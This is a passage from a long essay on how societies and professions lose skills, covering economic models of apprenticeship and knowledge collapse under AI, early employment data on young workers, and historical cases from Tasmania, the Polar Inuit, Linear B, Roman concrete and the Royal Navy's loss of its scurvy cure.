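The two 2026 papers broadly agree about the past but differ over how far it applies to AI. *Position* predicts that AI will break the earlier pattern if people delegate without clear limits, and calls for safeguards such as stated reasons, signs of uncertainty and a variety of sources. Margondai and colleagues give the older evidence more weight, but they say that whether generative AI departs from the earlier pattern is an open empirical question. Their view is better supported on whether tools weaken individual minds. The older evidence is much less useful for judging a whole society's competence, since almost all of it concerns what individuals can remember or work out.

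The historical record is also biased, because people write about losses that hurt them and seldom about skills they stopped needing. Harmless losses are therefore almost certainly more common than the record suggests, which favours the optimists' view.

But people may also fail to miss a skill because they don't know it has gone. Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet’s knowledge for their own*, found that people who used Google to answer general knowledge questions became more confident in their own memory and overestimated how much they would know without the internet. Braverman suspected that something similar happened in whole trades, where newcomers had never seen the older standard. Even if nobody misses a skill now, people may need it later.

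Calculators remain the most encouraging case, because researchers compared pupils who used them with pupils who didn't, and tested both groups without calculators. The pupils who had used calculators kept their arithmetic skills while schools went on paying teachers to teach arithmetic. An employer has much less reason to pay for such teaching when software already does the work.

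## Economic models of who pays to keep expertise alive

Employers had a reason not to pay for training long before software could do the work. The economist Gary Becker explained in the 1960s why firms won't pay to teach general skills, which are useful to every firm in a trade. Drafting contracts is a general skill, whereas knowing one firm's filing system is useful only to that firm. If a law firm pays to teach someone to draft contracts, a rival that paid nothing for the training can hire that person away with a higher salary.

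Becker didn't think this had to stop people from learning, because trainees could pay for their own training by accepting low wages. In many professions, trainees' routine work has covered the cost of their training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. The associate learns from the work, and the fees cover more than the associate's salary. In Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026), the law professor Nik Guggenberger says that junior work has always served both billing and training.

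If software reviews the contracts, juniors have much less useful work to offer in exchange for training. The firm could train them anyway, but a rival could still hire them afterwards. It is also difficult for juniors to borrow money for training, because a lender can't seize a skill if they default.

### How AI could shorten an apprenticeship

Garicano and Rayo (2013), in *Relational Knowledge Transfers*, showed how juniors and experts can keep such a bargain without an enforceable contract. Their model has one expert and one novice, who starts with no money, can't borrow, and can leave at any time with whatever they have learned. An expert who taught everything on the first day would get nothing, because the novice would leave. So the expert teaches a little for free, enough for the novice to start producing, and then hands over the rest gradually in return for everything the novice produces.

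Suppose the novice works unpaid for n years and then produces output worth 1 every year. Let δ, a number slightly below 1, be today's value of a dollar due in a year. Leaving at the start gives the novice a smaller output straight away, while staying gives the full output n years later, which makes it worth δ^n as much. The novice is therefore just willing to stay if their output starts at δ^n. It then grows at the rate of interest until training ends, so each year's output is worth δ^n in today's money, and the expert collects a total of

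n × δ^n.

A longer apprenticeship gives the expert more years of the apprentice's output but less output in each year. The total is largest when the apprenticeship lasts n = 1/|ln δ| years, where δ is the annual discount factor. The apprentice then starts at 1/e, or about 37%, of a trained person's output, which Garicano and Rayo (2017) call the "1/e rule". At an interest rate of 10%, the unpaid apprenticeship lasts about ten and a half years, even though nothing in the model prevents the expert from teaching everything at once.

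Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, add AI to this bargain. AI raises the floor, because a novice who can do no more than the software is no use to the firm. It may also raise the ceiling, by making fully trained people more productive. The paper compares the two with an "expertise leverage ratio":

value produced by a trained graduate using AI ÷ value produced by AI alone.

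Another 2025 version of the paper divides instead by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI, which should give nearly the same number. Training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI if the ratio is above e, but not if it is below e.

Suppose AI alone does legal work worth $100,000 a year, and a trained lawyer using it does work worth $400,000, a ratio of 4. Under the 1/e rule, the firm would teach a junior for free up to an output of about $147,000. That is more than the AI produces alone, so the bargain can go ahead as before.

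Suppose the AI improves until it does $200,000 worth of work alone, while the trained lawyer's output stays the same. The ratio of the lawyer's output to the AI's falls from 4 to 2. A junior who produces $147,000 is no longer worth having, so the firm has to teach more for free and has less training left to sell. If the arithmetic of the earlier model carries over, the unpaid stretch shrinks from ten and a half years to about seven. The firm may still find that worthwhile, but it gains less from training anyone as the ratio approaches 1. If the better AI had also doubled the trained lawyer's output, the ratio would still be 4. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo calls this "a race" between the floor, which is what the AI produces alone, and the ceiling, which is what the trained lawyer produces.

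The same article suggests remedies: juniors could agree to work for less after training, governments could offer grants or loans, and universities could teach students enough to start above the floor. Singapore already refunds up to 90% of wage costs to firms that provide certified training, according to Silicon Continent.

When the ratio is close to 1, a trained person adds little to what the AI does alone, so society loses little by ending the apprenticeship as long as the AI works. But the ratio excludes what a trained person would be worth when the AI fails, which matters most for fallback capacity.

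### Juniors with weaker mentors

A profession could also pass on less skill even if it keeps hiring juniors. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which people are novices for one period of life and experts for the next. Experts differ in skill. Novices start out identical, and each works for one expert, picks up that expert's tacit knowledge and becomes as skilled as the expert. Machines do some of the routine tasks, and each expert who produces anything hires several novices to do the rest.

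Novices will accept very low pay to work for the best experts, but they have no savings, so their pay can't fall below zero. The best experts therefore have more applicants than places, and the weakest experts can't hire profitably. The economy grows because each of the best experts passes their skill to several novices.

Ide's model can produce slower growth without any fall in entry-level employment, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are twelve novices and each expert needs four. The three best experts, with skill levels of 10, 8 and 6, hire them all, and the next generation's average skill is 8. Then software takes over some of the novices' tasks, so each expert needs only three. The remaining three novices go to a fourth expert, with a skill level of 4, who can now afford to hire. All twelve still have jobs, and output rises at once because the software does its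 tasks better than novices did and a fourth expert is producing. But the next generation's average skill is 7 instead of 8.

If novices could borrow, they would pay to stay with the better mentors. Because they can offer only their labour, the top experts have no reason to consider what the displaced novices would have earned later. Ide finds that this can leave people worse off overall, once the income of future generations is included.

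The effect can also go the other way. If the software saves so much supervision time that each expert can run two projects at once, each will need six novices. The two best experts will then hire everyone, and the next generation's average skill will be 9. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better than this scale effect, possibly because the time savings are still small or because experts can only pay attention to so many people. But Ide also says there is little direct evidence of AI moving novices between mentors. There are anecdotes of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

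Even in this model's bad case, skill keeps growing, only more slowly, which is far from a society losing its competence. The model matters more for measurement, because training could get worse while the number of entry-level jobs still looked healthy.

### When shared knowledge runs down

Professionals also learn from people they never meet. A doctor who works out a puzzling case may learn something about the disease that other doctors can use, though she makes the effort mainly to help her patient. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) ask what happens to this shared knowledge when AI takes away people's main reason to make such an effort.

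In their model, each person needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of their own case, such as this patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge. Each generation makes an effort h, which tells people about their own cases and adds a little to a shared stock of general knowledge, X. AI advises people on their own cases with accuracy τ. People choose the effort at which the benefit of a little more equals its cost:

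Δ · G(X) · λ₁ · g(σ⁻² + λ₁h + τ) = h^(α − 1).

The left side is the benefit of a little more effort, and the right side is its cost, with α setting how steeply that cost rises. Δ is the extra value of getting both kinds of knowledge right, and G(X) is the chance that the general knowledge is accurate enough. The sum in brackets is how precisely someone understands their own case, based on what they knew at the start (σ⁻²), what they learn by effort (λ₁h) and what the AI tells them (τ). The function g gives the value of a little more precision, which falls as precision rises. Better AI advice therefore discourages effort, while more general knowledge encourages it by raising G(X).

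The stock of general knowledge then changes from one generation to the next according to

1/X(next) = Σ² + 1/(X + λ₂ · I · h).

Here I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ₂ is how much their effort adds to the pool, and Σ² is how much the world changes between generations. X measures precision, so 1/X measures uncertainty. If people stop making any effort, uncertainty grows by Σ² each generation. With Σ² = 0.1, X falls from 5 to about 3.3 after one generation and to 1 after eight.

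Whether the stock of knowledge can collapse depends on how strongly people respond to incentives, measured by the elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1). When knowledge is already scarce, halving the stock cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 4, it also cuts the effort people make to a quarter. If the elasticity is above 4, effort falls faster than the amount needed, and a small stock shrinks toward zero. If it is below 4, a small stock recovers, and better AI lowers the level at which the stock settles but doesn't cause a collapse at any finite accuracy.

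Above an elasticity of 4, the outcome also depends on the AI's accuracy. Up to a threshold accuracy, a society keeps its general knowledge only if it starts above a tipping point, which rises as the AI becomes more accurate. Past the threshold, general knowledge declines to zero from any starting point, and the AI's advice becomes useless because nobody has the general knowledge to use it. Society may still have a good deal of knowledge just before the threshold, so the change can be abrupt.

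With an elasticity of 4, people would cut their effort by about a third if the reward for learning fell by 10% (0.9^4 ≈ 0.66). Such a strong response is easier to imagine for someone teaching themselves to invest than for a doctor, who has to complete years of training to practise at all. Acemoglu and colleagues make the same point about medical standards.

Pooling protects knowledge because the same effort adds more to the stock when more people share what they learn. A larger pool therefore raises the level of accuracy AI can reach before knowledge collapses, but only slowly. This threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of people in the pool, so in a very large community, squaring that number would only double the threshold.

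The model also implies that some AI advice makes people better off but too much makes them worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider "garbling", deliberately making the advice less precise so that people keep learning. Garbling would be hard to defend to a patient who was misdiagnosed because of it.

Knowledge in this model becomes outdated as the world changes, but none is lost when people forget or retire. That suits medicine, where new diseases appear, better than chlorine dosing, which changes slowly. If the world did not change (Σ² = 0), the stock of knowledge would never shrink. The model is therefore of little use for studying the loss of old tacit skills. Its baseline also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. In a variant where AI generates some, general knowledge still collapses, but not to zero.

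Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out older people. Each generation in the model makes one choice and disappears, so when the incentive to learn weakens, everyone learns less at the same time. Robbins points to research by the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues on women past childbearing age, who make up roughly a third of adult women in every human population studied and remain productive. Retired surgeons and senior engineers play a similar part when they correct others, teach and keep records. Their reasons for doing so have little to do with solving their own next case, so AI advice wouldn't weaken them.

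Robbins is right about the mathematics. Suppose older experts add a fixed 0.1 to the stock before each generation's changes, and nobody else makes any effort. With Σ² = 0.1 as before, the stock settles at about 0.95, which is far below 5 but leaves something to rebuild from. The objection is weak, however, because today's older experts learned from the work they did as juniors. If AI takes that work away, the next generation may have few such experts, and the fixed contribution will shrink as the present ones die. Robbins's remedy is to create paid positions for senior practitioners to check and correct what AI systems produce, but this also depends on juniors continuing to become senior practitioners.

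### Experts whom the firm can do without

Unlike juniors, who produce something in an ordinary year, a team that a company keeps only in case its automation fails may produce nothing for decades. Suppose an automated payments company has a 1% chance each year of an outage that would cost it $200 million and society as a whole, including the company, $5 billion. Employing people able to prevent that loss would cost the company $10 million a year.

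| | The company | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in an outage | $200 million | $5 billion |
| Expected yearly loss avoided (1%) | $2 million | $50 million |
| Yearly cost of the team | $10 million | $10 million |
| Yearly gain or loss from keeping it | −$8 million | +$40 million |

The company will dismiss the team even if its managers fully understand the risk. They would choose to keep it only if they expected the company to bear at least $1 billion of the loss. Making the company liable for the whole $5 billion might not be enough, because a company can lose no more than it owns. The managers' own incentives may be weaker still, because someone who cuts the team and stays for five years has about a 95% chance (0.99^5) of leaving before any outage happens.

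Five similar companies could share one team for $2 million each, which is what each expects to save, but each would prefer the other four to pay. A shared team also works only if the companies' systems fail at different times, and they may fail together if all five use the same AI model. A licensing rule could require every company to keep its own team, or the public could pay for a reserve.

The case for the team also depends on the estimates. If the team could prevent only a fifth of the loss, society would save $10 million a year and break even. The same would be true if the yearly chance of an outage were 0.2% instead of 1%. Nobody can estimate such small chances precisely, so companies and regulators may disagree in good faith about whether a team is worth keeping.

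### Young workers and fewer public questions

If the models are right about juniors, jobs that AI can do should already employ fewer beginners. The best-known evidence comes from the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues. AEI's *Learning by Doing* (2025) reports that their first results showed employment growth among early-career workers in AI-exposed jobs lagging 13% behind that of peers in less exposed fields since 2022, while employment of experienced workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, *No Widespread Displacement*, put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. Funcas' *Generative AI and the future of work and education* reports that at firms that adopt generative AI, junior employment falls by nearly 10% within two years, mainly because they hire more slowly.

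Law is the standard example in these arguments, but it fits this pattern less easily. According to Slaw's *The Hidden Economics of the Vanishing Apprenticeship* (2026), US legal employment was at a ten-year high in the spring of 2026, and firms were securing top law students two and a half years before they started, sometimes with five-figure payments. Total employment can stay high while jobs shift from juniors to seniors, and competition for top students is weak evidence about everyone else, but firms that pay in advance for juniors must expect them to be useful.

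The gap for young workers may also have causes other than AI. Companies that hired too many people in 2021 had to correct for it afterwards. Remote work may also contribute, because people can do many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, from home. A manager who finds it hard to teach beginners over video calls may prefer to hire someone experienced. Researchers could separate the effects of AI and remote work by comparing exposed jobs done at home with exposed jobs done on site. If the gap is just as large on site, remote work can't be the main cause.

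This distinction matters less for a profession's future competence than for predicting the effects of AI. Beginners who are never hired don't learn the job, whatever the reason, and those who are hired but rarely sit near an expert may pick up less tacit knowledge. None of the employment figures measure what juniors learn. Ide's model shows that juniors could learn less even if the figures showed no gap, and fewer juniors could learn more if each did harder work. Experiments on novices test learning directly.

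Acemoglu and colleagues offer different evidence for their own model. Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers answer each other's questions and anyone can read the answers. They cite del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), who found that activity on the site fell as people turned to AI tools for the same help. They also cite Lyu and colleagues (2025), who found that people read and contributed to Wikipedia less on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

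The model predicts this decline, because a programmer who gets a fix from an AI has no reason to post the question. But both versions of the model, with and without a collapse, predict less sharing, so the decline can't show which is right. Fewer posts also don't necessarily mean less new knowledge. Many questions on such a site are routine, and if those are the ones that disappeared, programmers may have lost little. Programmers may also still be solving hard problems but discussing them with an AI, which leaves the solutions in a company's private records. In that case the knowledge exists, but other programmers can no longer read it, and fewer people pool what they learn.

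## Technologies that past populations lost

When fewer people pool what they learn, they may lose skills they already have. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled how this could happen to people as clever and hard-working as their ancestors. He wanted to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tools than people on the Australian mainland when Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century.

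### Copying the best canoe-maker

Suppose everyone who wants to make canoes copies the best canoe-maker in the group. Most end up worse than the person they copied, because they can't see everything that person does. A few do better, through luck or a successful experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those. A large group has more learners, so it has more chances of producing someone better than the canoe-maker they copied.

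Henrich's formula for the change in average skill from one generation to the next is

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Here z̄ is the average skill and N is the number of people who learn from one another. Learners most often fall short of the skill they copy by α, and β measures how widely their results vary. Euler's constant, 0.577, appears because Henrich models those results with a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided curve.

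The formula combines a gain and a loss. The best of N people is better than the group's average by β ln N, so the average would rise by that much if everyone copied that person perfectly. But learners fall short of that person by α − 0.577β on average, which is a little less than α because a few lucky learners pull the average up.

Skill holds steady when the gain equals the loss. Setting the change to zero gives a critical group size of

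N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

A group needs about 616 learners to keep a skill with an α/β of 7, and about 4,550 to keep one with an α/β of 9. The table shows what happens to these two skills when a group shrinks from 5,000 learners to 1,000, with the change per generation in units of β.

| | 5,000 learners | 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Easier skill (α/β = 7) | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| Harder skill (α/β = 9) | +0.1 | −1.5 |

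A shrinking population should lose its most difficult techniques first. Over the same centuries, it may keep getting better at simple ones, though more slowly than before.

Halving the group always lowers the change in skill per generation by 0.69β (β ln 2), whether it had ten thousand learners or a hundred. A good teacher or manual can make up for this if it lowers α by the same amount. Variety among learners also helps, because if they all make the same mistakes, β is small and hardly anyone stumbles on an improvement. AI tutors could therefore help by lowering α, but do harm by lowering β if everyone learned from the same one.

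Taken literally, the formula implies that skill falls forever, because the change doesn't depend on people's current level of skill. Henrich assumes that they eventually switch to a simpler tool that a group of their size can keep making.

### Tasmania

People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when land still joined it to Australia. The rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants at the time of European contact. He excludes children, older people and one sex, since men and women did different work, which leaves about 800 learners. His formula implies that a group of that size can keep a skill only if α/β is below about 7.3.

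At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools had disappeared by about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear from sites across the island at about the same time, and early European visitors reported that Tasmanians were disgusted when offered fish. Stone tools gradually improved over the same period, as the model predicts for simpler skills.

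Other archaeologists have suggested that the Tasmanians gave these things up for good reasons, such as seals being a better source of food than fish in a cold climate. Henrich responds by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America. Tierra del Fuego is further from the equator and has similar winds and vegetation, yet people there used bows, barbed spears, fishing nets and sewn clothing. They also stayed in touch with larger populations to the north.

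The Tasmanian case is weaker than it looks. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) note that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Henrich's longer list, which includes nets and boomerangs, is of things they had "likely lost, or never developed". Bone points were also easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. According to Vaesen and colleagues, Tasmanians kept making much harder things, such as woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes. Henrich, however, describes these canoes as crude rafts that women sometimes had to pull while swimming.

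Even the evidence of fishing is in doubt, because one archaeologist thinks the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to the critics in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, but left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it. They added that a bone tool matters because of what people made with it. Some of the lost tools were probably used to sew warm clothes, which is harder than sharpening a bone. But nobody has measured α/β for any of these skills in Tasmania, so the record there fits the model but is only a weak test of it.

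### Parents or experts

Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people in small societies copy the best practitioner. Many studies find that they learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where everyone copies only a parent, or copies whatever most people do, large groups are no more skilled than small ones.

In his original paper, Henrich had allowed for people copying the best practitioner a share p of the time and their parents otherwise. He multiplies the whole formula by p, which slows change but leaves the critical group size the same. This result depends on children copying their parents perfectly. If they copied their parents as imperfectly as they copy an expert, the average loss would stay at α − 0.577β while the gain shrank to pβ ln N. With α/β at 7 and half of all copying from parents, the critical size would rise from 616 to about 380,000.

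Henrich and colleagues argue that children learn the basics from their parents and later turn to someone else if that person is clearly better. In one study, Aka foragers in central Africa said they had learned most skills from their parents, but the study also reported that young men learned to hunt elephants from great hunters. The argument is convincing for skills in which some people are much better than others. It is less convincing for everyday crafts, where learners have little reason to look beyond their family.

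### Counting tools

Islands are a good place to test the model because the sea limits contact between groups. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing tools of ten island groups around the time of early European contact, counting the kinds of tool and the working parts in each. A stick for prying clams off a reef counts as one part and a baited crab trap as sixteen, according to Matt Ridley's newspaper column on the study.

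Islands with more people had more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Better tools could also have caused the larger populations, since people with better fishing tools can feed more children. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (Read, 2012) examined data from Tasmania, the Arctic and Oceania and rejected the link between population size and tool complexity in all three.

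Studies of hunter-gatherers have mostly found no effect of population size on toolkits. Collard, Buchanan and colleagues (2013), in *Risk, mobility or population size?*, compared groups in western North America around the time of European contact. According to the commentary *Tool use as adaptation*, their results instead favoured the explanation that people make more specialised tools where food is more likely to run short. But in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, which covers 40 small societies that produced their own food, population size was the only factor that mattered, accounting for 27% of the variation in the number of tool types and 39% in the number of tool parts.

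Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation, and only two found the predicted link. Henrich and colleagues object that three of the six failures use the same or very similar data, and that another didn't test anything. They also say the studies counted the people in each group, when the model is about how many people share knowledge. Hunters who meet and marry across many bands may be part of a pool of thousands who share knowledge. This objection is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any failed test on unmeasured contacts.

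### Group size in the laboratory

In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Everyone first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, which earned more if it was made properly. In each round, players chose which to make, then could see how well the others had done and study one person's method. Larger groups improved their tools more often and were more likely to keep both skills. Small groups tended to fall back on the arrowhead and lose the net, as Henrich had supposed small real populations would.

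Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) had participants pass skills down a chain of ten laboratory generations, in which each newcomer learned from either one or five people in the previous generation. Successive generations with five teachers got steadily better at copying a picture in image-editing software, while those with one teacher showed no improvement. In another experiment, the first generation consisted of people trained to tie difficult knots. Later generations lost the skill in both conditions, but faster with only one teacher.

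Both results support the model, but they don't hold for every task. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), people folded paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four predecessors. Planes flew further over the generations only when people saw a single predecessor's plane. Seeing more planes may have overloaded people's memory, so that they copied less selectively.

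None of these experiments lasted long enough for anyone to master a trade. The game was also easy enough for a group of sixteen, so its results can't show whether a real craft needs hundreds of practitioners or thousands.

### Kayaks, canoes and mats

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland numbered perhaps 200 and lived for generations without regular contact with other people. Anthropologists usually say that an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people, who knew the most, and that the survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows and arrows or the pronged fishing spears called leisters. This made it much harder to hunt caribou and catch fish. In the 1860s a party of Inuit arrived from Baffin Island, in what is now Canada, and taught them these skills again.

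The kayak may have disappeared before the epidemic, since the British explorer John Ross met Polar Inuit in 1818 and reported that they had no boats. A shortage of driftwood or long years of heavy sea ice could also have made kayaks less useful for a time. But people took them up again quickly, which suggests that they hadn't stopped wanting them. They had gone without kayaks for at least forty years because nobody was left to show them how to build them, until a few visitors did.

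Henrich repeats similar reports that the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers published in 1912. The Torres Islands, in the Pacific, have plenty of wood, and the first settlers must have come in seaworthy canoes. By Rivers's time the islanders had only bamboo rafts, which were useless for fishing and too flimsy for travel beyond the island group. People on the neighbouring Banks Islands had lost canoes altogether, then gradually started making them again, but cruder ones than before. Henrich admits that Rivers's evidence is too limited to show why these losses happened.

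Tongan weavers lost a technique that had impressed Captain Cook's expedition, and later began to reconstruct it from a tattered specimen in a museum collection. The anthropologist Adrian Bell studied women learning the technique and used their results to estimate the model's α and β, one of the few attempts to measure these quantities in a real craft. According to Henrich and colleagues, his estimates suggest that the skill could plausibly decline again if the teachers weren't good enough.

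### Practitioners, not inhabitants

N counts only the people who practise a skill and learn it from one another, so a modern country with millions of people can still lose one. If forty engineers in a country of sixty million know how to design a certain kind of turbine, N is forty for that skill, unless they also learn from engineers abroad. By Henrich's formula, forty people can sustain a skill only if α/β is below about 4.3. This example is only a rough illustration, because engineers have textbooks, drawings and long training, which all lower α. Even so, organisations in rich countries have lost know-how held by small teams. The American nuclear weapons programme, for example, lost the know-how to make a material called Fogbank.

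Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023), in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, modelled what happens when a population divides its knowledge among guilds. In the model, people invent tools at a steady rate, and the population is more likely to forget a tool when few people know it. Dividing the work lets a large population know more in total, because no one has to remember everything. With the numbers they chose, a population of more than 813 people knows more with ten guilds than with none.

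The drawback is that each guild is small. In the simulations, a guild of 1,000 always knew between 2,766 and 2,964 tools, while a guild of 10 ranged from 12 tools down to none. Another comparison used two populations of 800 that each knew about 2,500 tools, one undivided and one split into ten guilds. When both populations varied between 600 and 1,000 people, the undivided one never knew fewer than 2,140 tools, but the one with guilds fell as low as 1,520.

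The model probably exaggerates the danger by assuming that guilds share no knowledge, when real guilds share some. On the other hand, it assumes that guilds always find recruits in proportion to the population. A real trade can shrink much faster than the population if its customers leave or a machine takes over the work.

### Writing in Greece

Clerks in the palaces of Bronze Age Greece kept accounts on clay tablets in a script called Linear B. The handwriting on the tablets from the palace at Pylos suggests that only a few dozen people wrote them. Nearly everything they wrote was palace bookkeeping. When the palaces fell around 1200 BC, the clerks lost their only employer.

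For roughly the next four hundred years, no writing survives from mainland Greece. Few people had known how to write, and they had no other use for the skill. Either might have been enough to end it. The old script never returned, but by the eighth century BC Greeks had adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians, a trading people of the eastern Mediterranean. The alphabet had about two dozen letters, while the old script had nearly ninety signs for syllables, so ordinary people could learn it, and they were soon scratching verses on cups.

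Greeks could have relearned writing sooner if they had wanted to enough, since people on Cyprus still used a related script. Their own Linear B tablets survived in the ground for three thousand years, but nobody could relearn writing from them because the script was unreadable until the architect Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952.

### Geared devices

In 1901 divers brought up corroded lumps of bronze from an ancient shipwreck near the Greek island of Antikythera. They turned out to be part of a hand-driven device, probably from the second or first century BC, that showed the positions of the sun and moon and predicted eclipses. Thirty of its gears survive. The next devices known to be as complicated are the astronomical clocks of fourteenth-century Europe, about 1,400 years later.

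Nobody knows how the skill disappeared. There can't have been many makers, or many customers rich enough to pay them, and workshops may have kept their methods secret. The mathematician Pappus mentions a book by Archimedes on building such devices, but no copy has survived. Secrecy is better documented for Greek fire, a burning liquid that the Byzantine navy sprayed at enemy ships. The emperor Constantine VII told his son never to reveal how to make it, and historians still don't know the exact recipe.

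Simple gearing survived. A sixth-century Byzantine sundial has a small geared calendar, and the scholar al-Biruni described a similar calendar in about 1000. European clockmakers therefore probably built on an old craft, even if they had to work out more complicated gearing for themselves.

The gap between the Antikythera mechanism and the next known machines of similar complexity may also be shorter than it appears. Bronze was valuable, so people melted down old machines, and later ones could easily have been lost this way. The Antikythera mechanism survived because it was at the bottom of the sea. Cicero described similar devices, but few historians would have believed that the Greeks could build anything so intricate if the wreck had not been found.

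### Roman concrete

Roman builders mixed lime with volcanic ash and rubble to make a concrete that could set under water. The Pantheon's concrete dome, about 43 metres across, has stood for some 1,900 years. After the western empire collapsed in the fifth century, hardly anyone there could pay for such large buildings, and builders used concrete less and less.

The written recipe for Roman concrete survived after builders stopped using it. Monks copied the Roman architect Vitruvius's book on building, which describes the volcanic ash and where to find it, and masons never stopped making ordinary lime mortar. But for most of the next 1,300 years, builders had no reason to build large concrete structures. In the 1750s the English engineer John Smeaton needed mortar for a lighthouse on the Eddystone rocks, which the sea constantly soaked. He experimented with different kinds of lime, found that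 limestone containing clay set well in water, and mixed the lime with volcanic ash from Italy. Others built on his work to develop modern cement in the nineteenth century.

Vitruvius may have left out an important detail, though. He tells builders to treat the lime with water before mixing it in, but in 2023 Linda Seymour, Admir Masic and colleagues proposed that the Romans mixed in quicklime while it was still reacting and hot, which left lumps of lime that could later seal cracks. Engineers built in concrete again without that detail, but they may have needed it to make concrete that lasted as long.

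### The cure for scurvy

Britain lost its cure for scurvy while still issuing what it believed was the cure. Scurvy, which is caused by a lack of vitamin C, used to kill sailors on long voyages. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave each of six pairs of sick sailors a different remedy, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice throughout the fleet in 1795, and the disease nearly vanished from its ships.

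Nobody knew why lemon juice prevented scurvy, and many doctors credited its acid. When the Royal Navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes in the 1860s, the change seemed harmless because the new juice was just as sour. But limes contain only about a quarter as much vitamin C, and suppliers' processing and storage destroyed much of that.

The mistake went unnoticed because steamships had made voyages so short that sailors rarely had time to develop scurvy, with or without juice. In 1875 and 1876, many members of a British Arctic expedition fell ill with it although their ships had issued lime juice all winter. Some doctors lost faith in juice altogether and blamed poisons in badly preserved meat. Robert Falcon Scott's men still got scurvy in the Antarctic in the early 1900s.

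Scientists rediscovered how to prevent scurvy partly by luck. In 1907 two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, were studying a different disease when they produced scurvy in guinea pigs. Unlike most animals, guinea pigs can't make their own vitamin C, so scientists could finally test which foods prevented scurvy. Chemists identified the vitamin in the early 1930s, some seventy years after the change to limes.

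Henrich's model can't explain why Britain lost the cure for scurvy, because the country had thousands of doctors and Lind's book was in print. The doctors had a remedy that worked but the wrong theory of why it worked, so they couldn't tell which changes would ruin it. They also had few chances to find out, because sailors on better ships rarely needed the remedy. Inuit hunters avoided scurvy throughout this time by eating fresh meat, but the prevailing theory gave British doctors little reason to learn from them.

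### Losses without witnesses

These cases are a biased sample, because a skill that disappeared without leaving an object, a text or a neighbour who remembered it would be unknown today. Permanent losses are therefore probably undercounted. Historians can also mistake a lack of finds for a lack of skill. Nobody can estimate from these cases how often societies lose knowledge or what share of it they recover.

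In four cases where a lost skill came back, something useful had survived outside the group that lost it, or in a simpler form within it. The Polar Inuit had visitors to learn from, the Greeks had the Phoenicians, the Tongan weavers had an old mat, and builders had masons who still worked with lime.

Connecting groups makes it harder, in one respect, to relearn a lost skill from a neighbour. In Henrich's model, contact helps because it adds learners. But the Inuit of Baffin Island could teach people to build kayaks because the epidemic in Greenland hadn't reached them. If two firms built turbines for every country, they might have more skilled engineers than any one country could support, but there would be no separate group to reteach the skill if those firms lost it.

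## Organisations that could no longer do what they had done

The Polar Inuit had no written instructions for building a kayak. Modern organisations keep drawings, procedures and databases, yet some have found they couldn't repeat their own work. Reports on these cases show what knowledge was missing from the documents and how hard it was to recover.

### Seven laboratories and a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at ordinary air pressure. The equipment was cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler type could build another in a few days. To trace how the skill reached Britain, the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to (*The TEA Set*, 1974).

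Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser, and some needed several visits. He heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

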